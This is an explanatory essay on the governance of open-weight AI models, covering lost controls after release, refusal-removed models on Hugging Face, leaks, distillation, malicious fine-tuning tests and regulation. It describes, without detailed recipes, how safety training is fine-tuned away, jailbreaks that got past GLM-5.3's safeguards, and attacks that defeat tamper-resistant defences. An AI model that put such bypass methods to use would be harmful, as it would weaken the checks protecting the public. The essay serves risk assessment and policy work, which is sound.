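A provider blocks a user by rejecting requests with a certain key or identifier. If the abuser on the biology study app had used a downloaded model instead, the requests would have had neither. Allowlists fail for the same reason. Anthropic can limit a firm's Red Team Access to 75 approved people, but a developer that publishes weights gives everyone the model's full abilities. Tse and colleagues point out that an open release has no way to admit some people and exclude others.

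When people run a model on their own or rented machines, the developer can't count their requests, and their speed depends on how much hardware they can pay for. If one rented machine can answer 20 requests a minute, 200 machines can match the 4,000 a minute that Anthropic allowed on its highest standard tier in May 2026. Large-scale abuse of an open model is therefore expensive, but the developer can't impose a lower limit after it sees misuse. If the company in the invented example by O'Brien and colleagues had published its weights, it would have had no cap on prompts per hour to restore.

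Developers restrict a model's capabilities mostly through the software around it. Whoever runs a downloaded copy controls that software and can add anything the developer left out, such as tools or fine-tuning. The developer can't send risky requests to a weaker model either, because those requests never reach the developer.

A developer can still forbid certain uses in a licence, but it has no logs that would reveal a breach. When a model runs on a provider's servers, the provider can add hidden marks to the text or images it generates. Tse and colleagues note that people who run a model themselves can leave these marks out, which makes it harder to trace, for example, thousands of invented news articles to the model that generated them.

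A shutdown affects only the developer's own service. If Anthropic had published Claude Fable 5's weights at launch, it could still have switched off its servers when the government ordered it to, but everyone who had already downloaded the model would have kept it. That would have defeated the purpose of the order, though it would have helped Legion, the legal software company that sued over the interruption, and researchers who wanted to repeat an experiment on the original version.

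Without logs, a developer may not learn that it has a reason to act. Anthropic's classifier blocked the researchers' chikungunya grant application, but no AI company would have seen the application if they had used a downloaded model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* similarly reports that Anthropic could detect the biological misuse it reported in September 2026 partly because Claude runs on a closed system. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the inability to monitor use and the inability to take back access as separate properties of open weights. Even if a developer learned of every abuse, it would still have no way to stop it.

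### Safeguards outside and inside the weights

A newly downloaded model usually still refuses some requests, because developers train their models to decline dangerous questions and this training changes the weights. Accounts, classifiers and logs remain on the developer's servers. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release.

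Anyone who can train the model further can train it to stop refusing requests. The same ability to adapt a model is part of why people value open weights, since it lets them teach the model a language that large companies neglect or a hospital's style of writing notes. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. Developers are working on training that resists such changes, but they can't yet rely on it.

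Refusals can also weaken by accident. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have found that training on ordinary, harmless data can cause this. A clinic that adapts a model to write appointment letters could end up with one that refuses less than the original, and wouldn't know unless it tested the model's refusals.

Trained-in refusals aren't very reliable on hosted models either. Customers can weaken them by fine-tuning a model on the provider's servers, and jailbreaks can get past them without any training. But the provider can still screen requests with a classifier, review the customer's account, and delete their fine-tuned model.

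Most abusers don't need to know how to modify a model. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. A skilled team can remove a model's refusals and publish the result for ordinary users to download, so the difficulty of modifying a model protects the public only until someone does this.

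### How common modified models are

Such models are easy to find. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had removed their refusals and found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed versions, which are easier to run on home computers. In late 2025, someone released a free tool that automated much of the work of removing refusals, and new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

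These figures are rough because a language model sorted the search results, nobody checked its sorting, and the study did not cover other sites or private copies. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 modified models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, using data up to March 2025. That is close to the 12,360 repositories of all kinds that 10a Labs counted a year later, so the totals probably depend a lot on what researchers include. Even so, both studies found thousands of models, as did a search for one common label, which CBS News reported in October 2026.

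By the earlier count, fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face were modified. That is not very reassuring, because someone who wants a model without refusals needs only one that works well. Downloads also seem to be concentrated on a few models. The modified models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads, but only about 8% had more than 10,000.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't always make it fully compliant or especially capable. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which modified models complied with about 74% of unsafe requests. About 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' collection have between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (roughly, weights), which makes them small enough to run on many laptops but far smaller than the strongest open models. Running and retraining the largest models takes expensive hardware and a lot of skill, so Tse and colleagues expect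 well-resourced groups to account for most misuse of those models. If a group publishes a modified version of a large model, other users don't need the skill to modify it themselves, but they still need the hardware to run it or a company willing to host it.

Some people who use these models mean no harm. 10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects that use or recommend modified models, and classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious, such as tools for writing malware. The others, which include many general chatbots and security tools, could serve good or bad purposes. For example, a security tester whose legitimate work keeps triggering refusals has good reason to want a model that doesn't refuse.

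### Why nobody can undo a release

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who write safety standards, calls this problem non-decommissionability. The catalogue explains that a developer cannot take a model out of service for good after releasing its weights, because it no longer controls the model or its use. This is true even of a careful, cooperative developer that wants to withdraw its model.

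Controls stop working partly because copies multiply quickly. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and counted more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026, or about two million per model. Hosting sites can delete their own copies, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined people can still get the model from someone who saved or reposted it.

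No one knows who holds the copies. The 3 billion downloads do not show how many people have one, because an automated system may download the same file every time it starts, while a person who passes the file to ten colleagues on a portable drive adds nothing to the count. A carmaker that discovers a fault can use registration records to write to the owners. The developer of an open model has no similar list, and even with one, the holders it most wanted to reach would have the most reason to ignore a notice.

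Releasing a corrected version does not replace the copies people have already downloaded. Suppose 100,000 people download a model, and 100 of them want to use it for crime. The developer discovers that the model is unusually good at writing malware and publishes a version without this ability. If the 99,900 honest users switch and the 100 criminals keep the old version, the correction does not reduce misuse at all. If everyone instead used the model through a provider that hosts it, the provider could replace it for all 100,000 people at once.

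Updates work much better against faults that hurt the people running the model, such as a tendency to invent drug doses, because those people want the fix, though they still have to hear about it and install it. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few open models underlie many products, one uncorrected flaw can cause failures in all of them.

In September 2026, the security company Mindgard got Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 to provide instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. CBS News reported that Mindgard had told Moonshot but had received no reply. Even if Moonshot had fixed the model the same day, the fix would have reached only its own service and the people who chose to download the new version.

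### When weights leak

A developer can lose control of a model through a leak, and Gipiškis and colleagues put leaked weights under the same entry as released ones. The best-known case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced on February 24, 2023. According to CyberScoop, Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. A week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and it spread quickly. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that anyone could download the model, alter it and use it as they wished.

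Within days, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove some copies, and Hugging Face did, but people were also sharing the weights directly with each other. Rejecting new applicants could no longer keep the model from anyone who had the link. Meta still published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, that July. LLaMA was much weaker than today's models, so the case is better evidence of how fast a developer can lose control than of how much harm a leak can do.

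A leak of a leading closed model today could be worse than a planned open release. A developer that plans to publish weights can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, but one that relies on classifiers has less reason to do so. For example, someone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5, because only the classifiers on Anthropic's servers separate the two.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though this doesn't rule out thefts that nobody noticed or disclosed. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. In Meta's case, no break-in at the company was needed, because it had already given copies to people outside it.

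### What a developer can still refuse

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* states that once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses its controls "with respect to that copy". All five kinds of restriction still work on the copy the developer hosts. Moonshot, for example, sells access to its Kimi models, and it can close accounts, limit requests, add classifiers and withdraw a model from that service just as Anthropic can.

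A user whom Moonshot bans can download the weights or go to another company that hosts them, and that company will decide for itself who may use its copy. The ban can still have some effect, because downloading and running a model takes more effort than opening an account. The effect is greatest for very large models, which few people can run at home, and there is hardly any for a model that fits on a laptop.

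A developer can also require people to apply or accept conditions before they receive the weights, which lets it refuse anyone it has not yet served. Gipiškis and colleagues note that the developer needs to vet each user only once, but that such agreements often do little to prevent unauthorised use or sharing. Suppose a developer approves a laboratory and later learns that the laboratory lied. The developer can reject the laboratory's next application, but it can't take the file back or stop the laboratory from passing it on.

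Limiting the weights to approved recipients also becomes less reliable as the number of recipients grows. If each approved laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 leaks them is about 5%. With 500 laboratories it is about 39%. The real risks are unknown and probably differ a lot between recipients, but the developer has to trust all of them, because one leak is enough to make the restriction useless.

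### From a hosted model to an open one

Even if a provider keeps its weights secure, another developer can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on the hosted model's answers. If that developer publishes the new model's weights, people whom the original provider would have banned can use those abilities.

Training a new model on another model's answers doesn't transfer the original provider's safeguards. For example, a collection of Claude's answers contains none of Anthropic's classifiers. The new model might learn some refusals if the collection includes examples, but the developer can leave those out. The developer can add its own refusal training before release, but others can then remove it.

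Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, and Qwen models account for 80% of the entries based on Chinese models in 10a Labs' collection. Many of those entries predate Alibaba's use of Claude, so they can't have benefited from it, but people who remove refusals clearly already know how to work with Qwen.

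According to Anthropic, while Zhipu (known outside China as Z.AI) was preparing to release GLM-5.3, it collected answers to hacking problems from another leading American company's model and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. Zhipu later published the weights, after what Tse and colleagues describe as controlled testing by vetted security partners. The testing may have made the release safer, but the company whose model supplied the answers had no say in it.

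Anthropic's account does not establish how much of GLM-5.3's hacking skill came from those answers, and Zhipu had its own data and researchers. Anthropic's own experiments suggest that a model trained on a leading model's answers can help people do dangerous things in biology or hacking, even when the answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If so, a provider can't keep dangerous abilities out of other companies' models just by refusing dangerous questions. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion and gives no figures for the effect, but a model that reasons better in general would plausibly also reason better about viruses.

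Open models would probably gain many of these abilities later even without distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. Shortening that delay by a few months could still matter if defenders are using the time to fix their software. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that if even one developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can use it instead of the restricted ones. Bans prevent less harm as these alternatives improve. Distillation is one way they improve, and the provider whose model supplied the answers can't reverse it by closing more accounts.

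## Deciding whether to release weights, and preparing for it

A provider that hosts a model can restrict it later, but a developer that publishes the weights gives up that option for every copy. The developer therefore has to consider both how dangerous the model looks now and how likely it is to turn out more dangerous.

An invented example shows when it is better to wait. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring 2 points more benefit a month than hosting the model, for two years. The model may also have a dangerous ability nobody has noticed, in which case publishing the weights would do 300 points of harm. The developer can publish now, or host the model for three months and publish only if nothing alarming turns up. If the ability exists, three months of use would reveal it two times out of three.

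| Chance of a hidden danger | Expected value of publishing now | Expected value of hosting for three months first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | About 29 |
| 1% | 45 | About 41 |

The two choices are equally good when the chance is about 3.5%. Above that, being able to change one's mind is worth three months of lost benefits. For a small model that resembles a dozen already published ones, the chance is probably well below 1%, so the delay mostly wastes time.

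The hardest number to estimate is the 300 points of harm. It should include only harm that wouldn't have happened anyway.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, existing open models and other sources, such as search engines and textbooks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess it. An assessor first identifies a specific threat, and works out how much of that risk exists without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily new defences could deal with the addition, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found too little of this comparison in existing research on misuse to say how much risk open models added.

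The comparison is easy to get wrong, because a closed model's abilities aren't all available to abusers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, compared Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders since April. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Despite the similar rates, GLM-5.3 could still add to what criminals can do, because they couldn't use Mythos Preview, and simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on the Claude models that had safeguards.

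Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in this conclusion, but others found similar weaknesses. The security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it set. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested what an attacker without much skill could do with GLM-5.3. The model built attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users. It succeeded against all six versions Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 of computing each. The same work used to need a lot of expertise or special access to a closed model.

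The $1,000 excludes preparation. In total, the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox. They spent about the same amount on Google's Chrome without breaking into it. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, although the two sets of attacks were not identical.

It's also unclear how much of the added risk comes from publishing the weights. No provider's safeguards, including Z.AI's own, interrupted Ament and colleagues, so a hosted-only GLM-5.3 with the same safeguards might have been just as useful to a criminal. The difference is that Z.AI could have improved a hosted-only version after reading their results.

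Marginal risk has a weakness as a rule for a whole industry, because each developer compares its model with the last one published. If ten developers in turn publish models that each make attackers 5% more effective than the previous model did, each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they have made attackers about 63% more effective. A developer can guard against this by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model from two years earlier.

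### How far open models trail closed ones

If other developers will soon publish a model with the same abilities, releasing the weights mostly makes the harm happen sooner. Several groups therefore measure how long open models take to match closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The time between those two dates averaged four months from January to late May 2026. The average would be six months if Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher instead of allowing for uncertainty.

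The gap is somewhat longer for hacking ability. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The US government's CAISI put the same model only about four months behind.

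The most recent figure for how far open models trail closed ones is from December 3, 2026. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises a tracker by Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models. For each open model, he counts how many days before the release of its weights a closed model with at least the same score first became publicly available. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By December 3, the gap had reached 93 days, because it grows every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

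Suppose a provider is thinking of publishing its best closed model. The weights would let criminals carry out ten more successful attacks a month than they could with anything else, until an equally good open model appears. The harm then depends on which estimate the provider uses:

| Estimate | What it measures | Gap | Attacks added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka's tracker, from HeadTopics | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro on release | 64 days | About 20 |
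| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May | 4 months | 40 |
| AISI | Hacking, two models | 4 to 7 months | 40 to 70 |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | 60 to 70 |

A provider worried about hacking should use a hacking estimate, which gives two to three times as many attacks as the newest general estimate. Even the longer estimates of how far open models lag may be too short. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and that leading laboratories don't always release their best models. *how far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. However, some hosting companies run open models badly, which may have exaggerated the gap on the private tests.

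For a developer of open models, the more relevant gap is its lead over its closest open rival. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro about ten weeks later, after early results suggested it might be even better at hacking. Z.AI could argue that it made these abilities openly available only about ten weeks sooner. But Moonshot could excuse its release by pointing to GLM-5.3, and if both had waited, attackers would have had neither model.

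A shorter gap between closed and open models reduces the harm from any single release, but gives defenders less time to prepare. AISI describes the gap as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with open models. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities during such a window. Fixing them all and getting the fixes to every user takes much longer, so a few extra weeks could help a lot.

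### Testing the model after harmful retraining

Anyone with a model's weights can train it further, so a developer needs to test more than the version it plans to publish. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, having kept those of its main language models private since GPT-3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before the release. The first was whether someone with bad intentions could retrain the larger model to reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards, in biology and chemistry or in hacking. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

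To answer the first question, OpenAI's researchers did the harmful retraining themselves and kept the resulting models private. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained one version on biology tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web, and trained another on hacking challenges in which it could write and run code. Both did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the High level. OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the retrained model had not reached High.

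For the second question, OpenAI ran its biology tests on other open models. On most of the tests, some existing open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but wouldn't advance them substantially. Epoch AI's general index is consistent with this. On that index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and a Qwen model that Alibaba had published eleven days earlier scores about 146, though the margins of error overlap.

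Retraining a model is a much better test than counting its refusals, because it assumes that attackers will remove them. OpenAI also used its own training software, which it called the best in the field, so most attackers in 2025 probably couldn't have done better. But the weights will still be available in 2030, when attackers will have better training methods and tools. The result therefore needs a margin of safety. A model that is just below the dangerous level on release day may pass it a year later, even though the published weights haven't changed.

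The two questions can also give different answers for the same developer. GLM-5.3 would probably have failed a version of the second question about hacking, since CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Z.AI didn't need malicious retraining to discover this ability because, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

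The developer also judges its own test, even though it wants to release the model. Outside testers could repeat the retraining before the release, but they would need the weights, a lot of computing power and the developer's trust. Government testers such as AISI and CAISI are the obvious candidates.

### Filtering the training data

If retraining brings out a dangerous ability, the developer can try to build a model that never acquires it by removing texts about the subject from the training data. An attacker would then have to teach the model the subject instead of just removing its refusals.

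*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at AISI, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and elsewhere, tested this in biology. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and left out texts that might help with biological threats. They then tried to put the knowledge back with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word pieces) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with protection added after the main training, which usually failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss in the filtered models' unrelated abilities.

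The researchers found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was supplied in the prompt. An attacker who connects a filtered model to a search tool may therefore get much of the ability back, at least for knowledge available online. OpenAI allowed for this in its test by letting the biology model browse the web, which a quiz of the model's memory alone would have missed.

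Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. Most users, including programmers, don't need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, so they lose nothing when a developer filters it out. Hacking skill overlaps so much with ordinary programming and debugging that a developer would struggle to remove it without making the model worse at both. The tested model is also small, at 6.9 billion parameters. A much larger model might infer more of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, so the result needs to be repeated with models as large as the ones people worry about.

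### Training the model to resist changes

The other approach keeps the training data and tries to make the finished model hard to alter. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues simulated an attacker during training. At each stage they let the attacker retrain the model, measured how much dangerous ability came back, and adjusted the original weights so that the next attempt would recover less. Their models resisted many of the retraining attacks they tried, including long ones.

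Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that modest changes to the attacks could defeat defences that had passed their inventors' tests. For one defence, shuffling the attacker's training examples could be enough. They concluded that it is extremely difficult even to measure how durable these protections are, and that developers can easily mislead themselves and others about it.

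Attackers have an advantage because a developer has to choose its defence before release, while attackers can try new settings for years and need to succeed only once. A developer shouldn't count on this kind of protection to make an otherwise unacceptable release acceptable.

Ordinary refusal training is even weaker. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but cautioned that people who run it themselves can bypass its safeguards however well it does on jailbreak tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused requests from AISI's testers, mainly on reverse engineering, but this hardly slowed them down.

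### Hosting the model first

A developer can learn how people use a model before releasing its weights. On August 14, 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. Only selected security partners could use it, and only in controlled environments.

Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.AI had added systems to screen risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training went out with the weights. During the two weeks, partners could find and fix flaws in their own software before everyone had the model, and Z.AI could have cancelled the release if the tests had gone badly.

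Two weeks is short for either purpose. Project Glasswing's members had about four months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 appeared. A partner that found a serious flaw on the first day would have two weeks to write a fix, test it and get millions of people to install it. The developer would also learn little about misuse during the hosting period if only vetted security companies took part, because none of them is likely to behave like a criminal. It would learn more from a wider hosted release, provided it kept logs and reviewed them.

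A hosted period is most useful if the developer decides beforehand what would stop the release. It could commit to keeping the weights private if partners find that the model can break into well-defended networks without help, or if a retrained version reaches a certain score. Otherwise it will choose its threshold after it has announced the launch, with competitors close behind. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using the companies' most capable hacking models.

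Developers are generally waiting longer before publishing weights, though not always for safety reasons. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days for Llama 3.1. RedMonk thinks the reasons have shifted from safety reviews towards commercial ones. A company earning money from the hosted version has a commercial motive to delay, as a cautious developer would, but it also has a motive to release the weights when sales fall.

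A developer can also publish a smaller model and keep its best one private. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a free licence, while the licence for the 2.4-trillion-parameter version restricts commercial use. A licence won't stop a criminal, so a developer worried about safety could instead publish only the small version. People could then study the model and run it on modest hardware, while the strongest abilities stayed on the developer's servers, where it could still cut off access.

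### What openness gives people

Research is the best-known benefit of releasing weights. Some safety research needs the weights, including part of AISI's work on what goes on inside models. Researchers who keep a copy can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

Privacy matters most to organisations that can't send their data to another company. Pierre Stock, a vice president at the French developer Mistral, says in CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) that financial companies and others in regulated industries are especially keen on open models. They can adapt a model to their own systems and use it to build their own cybersecurity defences. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to choose between zero data retention and having a reviewer read its records.

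Open models also make AI cheaper and put pressure on closed providers. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, so these costs aren't directly comparable. But where it could reliably solve a task that Opus 4.5 also solved, it cost 28 cents instead of $12.50. Low prices also help criminals, as Britain's cyber agency found in November.

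After the Fable 5 suspension, supporters of openness put more emphasis on having AI that nobody else can shut off. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued that two events that June had shown how easily others could take AI away. Anthropic had limited what AI developers could do with its model, and the US government had then caused everyone to lose access to it. Ng expected businesses and countries to look for AI that others could not terminate, just as China had put more effort into its own chips after the United States restricted its access. He also pointed out that Anthropic, like everyone else in the field, had benefited from research that others published freely.

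Customers seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported in July that Washington's unpredictable decisions about access were encouraging people to adopt Chinese open models. Lower prices and better models also encouraged them, so it's hard to say how much the suspension contributed.

Some users of open-weight models can still be cut off because they can't run the largest ones themselves. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September report by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. The report lists a setup of at least 64 AI processors for Kimi K3, whose weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and describes such a model as open but not runnable by most people who hold it. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader on a general index,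 and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. A government or a bank can buy the hardware for the largest models. A small business will usually rent access from a hosting company, which can cut it off, although the business can then move to another company that hosts the same model.

Open weights help defenders as well as attackers. Z.AI reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 were critical or high in severity. Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in is the most quoted example. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because a ransomware gang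 can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, but Delangue's argument works better for companies with their own security engineers, which can install a fix the same day.

### The case for keeping control

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They accepted that openness helps outsiders check models, speeds up useful work and spreads control over AI more widely. But they doubted that it would make models safer in the way it often makes ordinary software safer. Developers can usually fix a flaw in open software and send out an update, but nobody knows how to fix a dangerous ability in a model as cleanly.

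Seger and colleagues proposed that developers seek the benefits of open weights in other ways, by giving researchers privileged access, releasing models in stages, letting outside auditors examine them, and involving more people in decisions about them. O'Brien and colleagues' argument for corrections after release is another reason to keep the weights private.

These alternatives replace some benefits of openness better than others. Researchers with special access can do a lot, although the developer chooses who gets it. Z.AI's offer to scan open-source software for bugs uses a hosted service and would work equally well with private weights. But no form of hosted access gives a company a model that its provider can't withdraw, because hosting is meant to let the provider cut off access.

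The disagreement therefore depends partly on which losses of access people fear. Someone who expects governments and companies to cut off only dangerous people will see little harm in letting them keep that power. The June order gave everyone else a reason to doubt that they will use it so narrowly. But a company that wrongly cuts off access can restore it, whereas a developer can't take back a dangerous model after publishing its weights.

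This asymmetry favours hosting a model whose dangerous abilities are well beyond those of existing open models, at least until defenders have had time to use it. It's a weak argument against publishing the many models that add little to those abilities, because publishing them benefits research, privacy and independence and does almost no added harm. The hardest cases are models like GLM-5.3, which is only months ahead of open rivals but in an area where a few months can matter a great deal.

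### Law and policy on open releases

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report President Biden had requested on the risks and benefits of open models. The agency judged open models by their marginal risk, and found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, and be ready to act if the risks grew. This was reasonable when open models could do little hacking on their own, but the report is now mainly of historical interest because the administration has changed and there is much more evidence to evaluate.

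The Trump administration has so far left open models alone. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that on August 4, 2026, officials told AI companies that the administration's voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours. The programme therefore leaves out the models for which early testing would be most useful, because a government could do least about them after release. But the government might have struggled to test them before release anyway, since the programme is voluntary and many of the leading open models are Chinese.

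Some officials had wanted to go further. In late July, the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then published a letter against restricting open models. Google and OpenAI signed a day later, and 235 companies had signed by that weekend, according to @IT. Anthropic was not among the first signatories, and its chief executive has called for mandatory safety reviews of open and closed models alike. Many of the companies had commercial reasons for their positions. Nvidia sells chips used to run open models, and Anthropic competes with free, downloadable models.

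The European Union's AI Act partly exempts open models. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use, doesn't have to prepare some of the documentation that the Act requires from other providers. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer then has to test the model against misuse, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, whether or not it plans to publish the weights.

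Several well-known open models fall below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for gpt-oss-120b, 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> for Kimi K2.5 and 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> for DeepSeek-V3.2. The largest open models of late 2026 may well exceed it. But a threshold based on training can miss a model that took less computation to train but was trained specifically to find security flaws, unless the Commission notices and designates it. Some of the duties also fit open models badly. A developer can test a model thoroughly before publishing it, but afterwards it has no logs to search for incidents. Protecting the file from theft also makes no sense once anyone can download it.

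In the United States, a law requiring a licence to publish weights would face a challenge on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. The closest precedents concern software. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the source code of an encryption program was speech, and that the government couldn't require its author to get a licence before publishing it. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final decision. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but allowed limits aimed at what the code does.

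Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but weights come from a training process, and nobody can read them as an argument or an explanation. Still, researchers publish weights to share their findings, and others learn a lot by studying them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. American courts already require such protections, including quick decisions and prompt review by a judge, when the government licenses films. These would have helped Anthropic in June. But a judge who allows a release by mistake can't reverse it later, so the government would need its evidence ready before the developer uploads the weights.

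## What can still be done after an open release

A developer that has published a model's weights can't switch off other people's copies. Websites that store the files, companies that sell access to the model, and data centres that rent out computers to run it can still hinder an abuser. The people an abuser wants to harm can also protect themselves. How much any of them can do depends mainly on where the abuser's copy is running.

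### Licence terms

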